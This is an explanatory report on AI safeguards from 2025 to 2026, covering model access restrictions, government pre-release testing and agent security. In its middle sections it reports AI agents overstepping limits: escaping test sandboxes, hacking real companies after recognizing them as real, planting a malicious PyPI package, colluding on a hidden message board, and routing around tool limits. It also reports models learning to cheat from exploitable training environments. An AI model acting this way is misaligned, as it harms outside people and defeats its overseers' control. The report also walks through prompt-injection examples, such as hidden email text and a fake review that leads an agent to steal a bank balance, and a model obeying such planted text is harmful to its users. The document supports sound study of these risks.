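Anthropic offered evidence that outsiders could check when it restricted Mythos Preview, although some people thought the secrecy was a sales pitch. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which commenters compared the model with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first withheld over safety concerns. The flaws that Anthropic described in detail were real enough for the software's maintainers to patch them. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text that is practically impossible to match with a different text. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can check that it had written them down in April. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting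 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for restriction on the day of the announcement. Anthropic later charged the same price for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, so it did not charge extra for exclusivity.

The complaint that restriction favors large companies is stronger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Claude through their clouds, were among the first to get Mythos Preview. So were the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors did not get it. Anthropic could reasonably reply that fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses them. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described adding Mythos to existing security products, which lets smaller organizations, such as a hospital, benefit from the model's work without having access to it. Independent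 researchers could apply for Mythos-class access from October, six months after the launch partners got it.

In biology, Anthropic itself has privileged access. While Fable 5 was sending customers' biology questions to Opus, Anthropic's scientists were using Mythos 5 to design proteins, and the company said it was investigating strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that this work had moved from computers into a laboratory. Anthropic now decides which of its potential competitors in medicine may use its best model, and an applicant it rejects can't tell whether the reason was biosecurity. None of this shows that Anthropic blocked biology to hold back other drug developers, which would be an odd move for a company that also sells to them.

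The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, is more worried that governments might require every new model to copy the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch. People then could not ask any of those models about their own health or their coursework. The August revision fixed most of that problem for Fable, but a regulation would take much longer to revise than a classifier.

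## Safeguards on agent products

Misuse classifiers and access limits mainly guard against users who want to cause harm. AI agents, models that can browse websites, click buttons and run code, can also cause harm while carrying out an innocent request. Someone has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it does damage, but an agent may send an email or pay a bill before anyone notices the mistake.

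The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent reads and obeys them. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains invisible white text telling the agent to forward every message with the word "confidential" to an outside address. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. Browsing increases the risk because any page or advertisement could carry instructions, and the agent can act on them in many ways. Bans and identity checks don't help, since the attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company.

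### What an injected instruction has to get past

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent that could use a browser, in January 2025 and replaced it with ChatGPT agent that July. Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, in August, and Google described the protections for its own Chrome agent in December. If a user asks one of these agents to buy a T-shirt, a fake review on the shop's website could contain instructions for the agent to open the user's bank account and send the balance to another site.

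The model's training may be enough to stop prompt injection. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for refusing to follow them. When a new attack works on a current model, the company adds it to a library used to train later models. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes another technique, spotlighting, which tells the model to prioritize the user's instructions over anything on the page.

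Classifiers scan what the agent reads for attacks. Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls probes, check each page or email Claude opens. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Google's stricter classifier prevents the agent from acting on flagged content.

If the fake review gets past both layers, the agent will try to open the bank's website. In the 2025 pilot, Claude could not visit financial sites or some other risky sites, such as those with pirated content, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Users could also restrict Claude to particular websites. Google's agent can visit a bank's site but has to ask the user first. Chrome checks the site against a fixed list, so the wording of a review can't stop the agent from asking.

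Google also limits each task to relevant websites. Its design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content chooses the sites, and it should leave the bank off both lists. Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the second list. Chrome also stops the agent from opening web addresses the model made up, unless they are known public ones. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to put the bank balance in an address, and opening that address would send the balance to whoever runs the site.

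ChatGPT agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer on OpenAI's servers with limited network access for running commands. This keeps a hijacked agent away from the files on the user's own machine. Claude works in the user's browser with the user's existing logins, which is more convenient but gives an attacker more to steal.

Before Chrome carries out an action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic judges whether it serves the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but not the page, so a fake review on the page can't influence it directly. If the user asked Chrome to buy a T-shirt and Chrome tries to send their bank balance somewhere, the critic should veto the action.

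The last safeguard is user confirmation. Operator was designed to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and ChatGPT agent asks before sensitive steps such as checkout. Google's agent asks before it signs in with a saved password, and Parker writes that it "will try to pause" before payments and messages. The commitment to try to pause is weaker than the fixed list of sites, because the agent must first recognize that an action is consequential.

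Anthropic has since relaxed the confirmation requirement in its Chrome extension. During the pilot, users had to confirm high-risk actions such as publishing or buying something. When the company released the extension to all paying customers in 2026, it added a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and approves the ones that look safe, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Users can switch off automatic approval. It may be safer than constant confirmation requests, since people who see dozens of them tend to click yes without reading, but it replaces a person's judgment with another model's.

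### How often the attacks work

For the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude against 123 attacks based on 29 scenarios, letting it act without human approval. In one attack, an email said that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be a good idea. Anthropic did not recommend running the extension without approvals, so most users in the pilot should have faced less risk than in these tests.

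By November 2025, Anthropic had cut the attack success rate to about 1 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and new safeguards, though this was on a different test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. In 2026 the company returned to the evaluation it had developed for the pilot and found that no attack succeeded against its newest models, even without probes or classifiers. It retired that test and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

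| Test | Model | Attack success without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes from November 2025) |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

The results for Opus 4.5 are the most informative. Anthropic had advertised a 1 percent attack success rate for the model, but 17.6 percent of the new attacks succeeded, and the best safeguards of November 2025 barely helped. The two tests differ in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that the defenses worked well against attacks similar to those Anthropic already knew about. The zeros for 2026 could look just as optimistic after the next set of attacks. Anthropic's help pages give a rate below 0.08 percent for Opus 4.8, but that test also combines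 known techniques.

Even a 0.3 percent success rate could matter, because an attacker can show the same malicious review to many agents. If 100,000 agents read it and 0.3 percent obeyed, the attack would harm 300 users. But Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

Google tracks how often attacks succeed whenever its engineers change the Chrome agent, but Parker gives no figures. OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a problem indefinitely, much like scams aimed at people, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

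Attacks also still work outside the companies' tests. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how a request to summarize a web page was enough to take over Anthropic's coding agent in 2026. Since mid-August, Claude Code had by default chosen and run its tools without asking first. The attack led it through small steps that were each defensible, such as following a redirect and unpacking an archive. A safeguard that judges one action at a time can easily miss such an attack.

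### Two flaws in ChatGPT agent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent and kept testing it after its July release, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two new software flaws and a way to combine prompt injection with ordinary hacking. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to control the agent's virtual computer for that session and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in.

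CAISI initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then bypassed those protections by hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

OpenAI fixed the flaw impressively quickly, partly because it owned the virtual computers. But customers were already using the product, and the sandbox protected their files but not the accounts they had logged in to inside it. The "High" biological safeguards that OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT agent did not help against an attacker who wanted access to someone's email. The layers of protection also did not fail independently, since CAISI used a weakness in one to defeat another.

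### What agent developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far more about their agents' safety than most developers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety test results, and 23 had no public information about outside testing. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

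Some of these agents may have safeguards that nobody has described, but the companies had four weeks to submit corrections and only four of them sent substantive comments. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot had information in one.

Almost all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The system cards for those models include little about the tools, memory and permissions that other companies add, which create much of an agent's risk. Unlike ChatGPT agent, Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, does not pause for approval at sensitive steps. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, although security researchers had found several prompt injection flaws in it in 2025. A frontier lab that asks its users for more confirmations is therefore competing with products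 that interrupt users less, some of them built on its own models.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside companies during tests, though no attacker had hijacked them. On July 21, OpenAI reported that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment and had then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

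Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

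- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, but it didn't stop the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to PyPI, a public registry of Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early on, Claude's reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
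- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

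Anthropic had run the tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. The company said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behavior. That is plausible for classifiers that look for hacking. Defenses against prompt injection would have helped much less, because the agents were pursuing their assigned goal too far, at the expense of people outside the test. A classifier that checks whether an action matches the user's request is unlikely to stop an agent from hacking when its task is to hack.

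The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, are milder but closer to what customers do with agents. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to open web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic said the practical impact was minimal. Still, the link-shortening case is a warning about permissions, because the agent treated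 a limit as an obstacle to its task.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first signs of a problem. Before restarting them, it built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

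Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices the company now asks of outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default the sandbox has no internet connection, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They first have the model try to escape, under close supervision. They also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another way. Prompts should give limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false.

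In October, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This reduces the danger to outsiders but may make the tests less accurate predictors of how an agent will behave on the real web. The UK AI Security Institute also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

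California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now uses AI to sort almost all of its initial security alerts and to search its systems for possible attack routes. People remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

Anthropic thinks flawed training contributed to its incidents. Models learn by practicing tasks that software scores automatically, and some of these tasks reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. To test the effect of such flaws, its researchers trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox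 and attack outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

This is fairly direct evidence that working quickly had weakened a safety check. It is also evidence that Anthropic would slow down to repair one, since the freeze came three months before it discovered the incidents.

### Safeguards that customers want

Most defenses against prompt injection protect the person who pays for the agent, so even a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to build them. Companies also use them as selling points. Google Cloud promotes the User Alignment Critic to businesses, and Anthropic said its defenses gave it the confidence to offer Claude in Chrome on every paid plan. These safeguards are weak evidence of what a company would sacrifice for the public, but they do show competition raising standards where the buyer would suffer the harm.

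Measures that protect other people are less common. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify where they came from. Signing also has a commercial benefit, because websites may be more willing to admit an agent they can identify.

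Anthropic's slow release of its Chrome extension is somewhat better evidence of restraint. The company took about a year to go from pilot to general availability, while Perplexity was already offering Comet. But an early disaster would have hurt Anthropic too, and it had opened the extension to Max subscribers in November 2025.

Containing agents during tests does little for customers directly, and pausing tests or training can delay the next model. The pauses of summer 2026 were therefore a real sacrifice, but they were limited and followed embarrassing failures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Anthropic made a more impressive decision in early April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features until the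 teams had met set goals. The move was partly meant to protect the company's own model weights and customer data, but it delayed product development and came months before the break-ins became public.

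## Government testing before release

A company that tests its own model also interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Government testing lets someone outside the company examine the model before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this testing. Both rely on voluntary agreements with companies, and neither can stop a release. In June 2026, however, another part of the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model three days after launch.

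### How a test runs

Testers measure both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and they need a different version of the model for each. A refusal reveals little about a model's ability, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Companies therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. To test safeguards, the testers attack the version customers will get. They learn more if they can also switch off one layer of safeguards at a time, because when an attack fails against five layers together, they can't tell which one stopped it.

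The tests focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, where governments know things that companies don't. A weapons specialist with a security clearance can tell whether a model's answer would solve a real problem in making a weapon, but can't share that knowledge with Anthropic. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

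Testers usually have days or weeks, and they have to fit into the company's launch schedule. Testing an early version of the model leaves more time to fix problems, but the company may change the model afterward, so the results may not apply to the version it releases.

The company and other government agencies see far more of the test results than the public does. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it did not list the models or the findings. The British institute publishes more, though its 2025 trends report did not name the two models whose safeguards it compared. The public often learns about a government test only from a few paragraphs in the company's system card.

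If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and advise it to wait, but the company decides whether to release the model. NIST says the agreements are meant for "driving voluntary product improvements" and for giving the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. Because the testers need the company's cooperation to test its next model, they have a reason to avoid embarrassing it in public.

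### From Bletchley to five companies

In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, leading AI companies and a group of governments agreed that governments should test new models before release. The agreement was not binding and did not settle which models it covered, when testers would get them or what access they would have. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the large companies had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute models before release, and that Google DeepMind was the only one known to have given it some access. Company executives said testing by several governments would be hard to organize.

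The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, covering major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, and the American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past them in most cases.

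The test had produced a clear negative result about a safeguard, but this did not delay Anthropic's release of the model. The release was reasonable under Anthropic's policy, since the company considered the model well below the threshold for ASL-3 and did not yet depend on strong safeguards against jailbreaks.

The US institute came out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump repealed when he returned to office. In June 2025, the Trump administration gave the institute its present name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute kept testing models, though many had expected it to move from AI safety to speeding up AI. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days in the spring of 2026, and Chris Fall replaced him.

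On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought the number of participating companies to five. CAISI had done 40 evaluations in the 20 months since the first agreements, or about two a month, although the total may include models it tested only after release.

The three new agreements were only partly voluntary. A day earlier, news had come out that the administration was considering an order that might require government clearance for new models, and a company that expected such an order had good reason to agree to something milder. Even so, Britain's experience in early 2024 suggests that a written agreement with a particular agency produces much more access than a promise at a summit.

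### What British testers found at OpenAI

The best-documented case of government testing that improved a safeguard began in May 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute started trying to bypass the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI described the testing that September in its account of working with the US and UK governments.

OpenAI gave the testers much more access than an ordinary attacker would have. They could use prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. They also learned how the monitoring system worked and could read the monitor's reasoning about each conversation. This access makes it much faster to find ways around the safeguards. If a request gets through, an outsider knows only that it worked, but a tester who can see that the monitor misclassified it as vaccine research can try the same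 disguise on more dangerous questions and tell OpenAI exactly which mistake to fix.

The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the software around the model, some by changing how it enforced its rules and others by training its classifiers on the new attacks. CAISI's testing of ChatGPT agent also led OpenAI to fix two software flaws.

The testers found problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed, or at least had not fixed, and found them before criminals did. A dozen reports don't show how many weaknesses remain, though, and a company that fixes every reported problem may still have a system that the next skilled attacker can break. OpenAI also gets expert attackers for free and can mention the testing to customers, so a company has little reason to refuse this sort of help, whatever it thinks about safety.

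### The executive order of June 2026

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release, officials in Washington began planning a more formal review. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the first attempt collapsed. On May 20, the White House invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the next day. It canceled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some of them were already on their way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to relay concerns that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

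The leaked draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The version that Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) set out how the process is supposed to work:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They had 60 days to do it.
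2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model next, so that they can fix their systems before attackers have it.
5. The developer releases the model to the public.

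The public may wait longer than the 30 days, since that period comes before the trusted partners get the model. The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

A 30-day review is much easier to carry out than a 90-day one. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited a recent three-month period when companies released six models. At that rate, 90-day reviews would put six models in testing at once, and 30-day reviews would put two. They were not sure that CAISI had the staff for 90-day reviews. But 30 days may be too short to discover a subtle problem, have the company fix it and test the fix.

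The order's benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that is unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not count as covered, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on money from AI developers, check the NSA's assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A security company that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors has a commercial advantage, and without criteria, a competitor that the government leaves out has no way to argue its case.

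### Three days of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and within days Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version for vetted organizations. Export controls restrict who can receive or use a technology, and they can apply to foreigners in the United States as well as companies abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including its own noncitizen employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in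 real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied with the decision but disputed it. According to a summary of its statement in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026), the company said that the jailbreak was narrow, not universal, and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to every company, nobody could release a new model.

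The last argument is hard to dismiss, since by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A rule that a model must have no known jailbreak would have kept all of those systems off the market. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept his access, while a Canadian hospital trying to protect its network would have lost it.

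The government also had a case. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that a model of this class was too dangerous for general release. It then released one, relying on its classifiers, and outsiders got past them almost immediately. Officials had little time to find out whether the flaw was minor, and they had no milder legal tool ready because the executive order had explicitly created none. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in late May that without a settled process, the White House would respond to an AI threat with whatever it could put together quickly. It did so less than three weeks later. The order they had wanted was in place by then, but its review process was still being designed.

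Negotiations lasted two and a half weeks. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

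The suspension cost Anthropic 19 days of Fable sales, though customers could still pay for its other models. That was nearly seven times the cost of Anthropic's own broad block on biology in Fable 5, which over eight weeks lost the equivalent of at most 2.8 days of sales, by the rough estimate used earlier. A company planning its next launch now had to consider that a weak safeguard could take the product off the market, which made a few more weeks of testing look cheaper.

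### GPT-5.6 starts with a small group

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in several rounds before launch and found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI could fix each jailbreak after the testers reported it.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it gave the model only to a small group of partners. It said that the US government had requested this, and that it had told the government about the model's capabilities and who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration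 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| British tests before launch | Progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| What it did | Imposed export controls | Asked for a limited preview |
| Could the company refuse? | No | Legally yes |
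| Effect | 19 days offline | About two weeks with selected partners only |

On this evidence, the model with the worse test results got the milder treatment. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the institute had much less time with Fable 5 and might have found a universal jailbreak if it had had longer. The two models may also have differed in how much damage a successful jailbreak could do. But OpenAI consulted the government before launch, while Anthropic's product was already public when its trouble started, so the government had to respond in a hurry. Delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a product people are already using.

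No public statement connects the British findings to the American request. The administration may have acted on those findings, on CAISI's own tests or on the memory of Fable 5. The case therefore shows that a government changed a release, but it is weaker evidence that test results prompted the change.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events amount to licensing without a law, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and was not really free to refuse the request. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that governments sometimes need the power to restrict a model. It objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any limit on favoritism. The president could let only one political party use a new model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor launch. The administration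 was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to designate a supply-chain risk.

By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks's prediction that voluntary review would become licensing had therefore partly come true within weeks. But the change began with export controls, which the government could have used without the order. A public process with fixed deadlines might have restrained the government more than having no process did.

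### A framework that only the companies can read

The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in early August and discussed it with companies at the White House on August 4. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed it was done but would give no details. What the public knows comes mostly from people who talked to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework works roughly like this:

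- It covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without defining either of these terms clearly.
- During the 30-day review, the model sits in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- The government encouraged companies to hand over a version as close as possible to the one they will release.

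Asking for a nearly finished version makes the results more relevant to what customers get, but leaves less time to fix problems. OpenAI needed a week to correct the DNA-screening problem that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. A similar discovery on day 28 of a 30-day review would force the company to choose between a delay and a hurried fix.

Leaving out open models is the strangest choice. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall downloaded weights. The administration may have wanted to avoid burdening developers who compete with Chinese open models, or it may have judged that American open models were still too weak to worry about. Neither reason will hold for long if open models stay only months behind closed ones.

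AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, noted that only participants such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia would know the details of the White House framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. That had not changed by October 13, when Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with other governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration has since declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration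 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has reason to keep the hacking tasks in its benchmark secret. If it published them, developers could train models to fail them, and attackers would learn which skills the NSA worries about. This doesn't explain why the deadlines, the appeals process (if there is one) or the criteria for trusted partners have to be secret. Unless these are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats two companies alike. Any future claim that a model "passed" would also mean almost nothing to the public, because outsiders don't know what passing requires.

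### Washington and London

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before an American review (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Kelly reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

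The request had some logic, since a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is sensitive to share abroad. But the British testers had found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round, and such weaknesses were more likely to reach the public while the testers could not see new models. The administration reversed itself within about two weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British arrangement is fragile because the institute has no legal right to see an American model, so a request from Washington was enough to interrupt work that had been going on for more than a year.

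In October, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report security incidents involving their models and warned them against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". At its first official meeting, on October 15, it began a 120-day effort, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It planned an early-warning system for breaches and jailbreaks but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, six companies agreed with the task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. The agreement is also voluntary, and it sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

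### Reports of shortened tests

If competition weakens safety as the race-to-the-bottom thesis predicts, shorter testing is an obvious sign to look for, because cutting a month of tests gains a month on a rival and customers can't see the difference. Journalists have reported OpenAI cutting tests short at least twice.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

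In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

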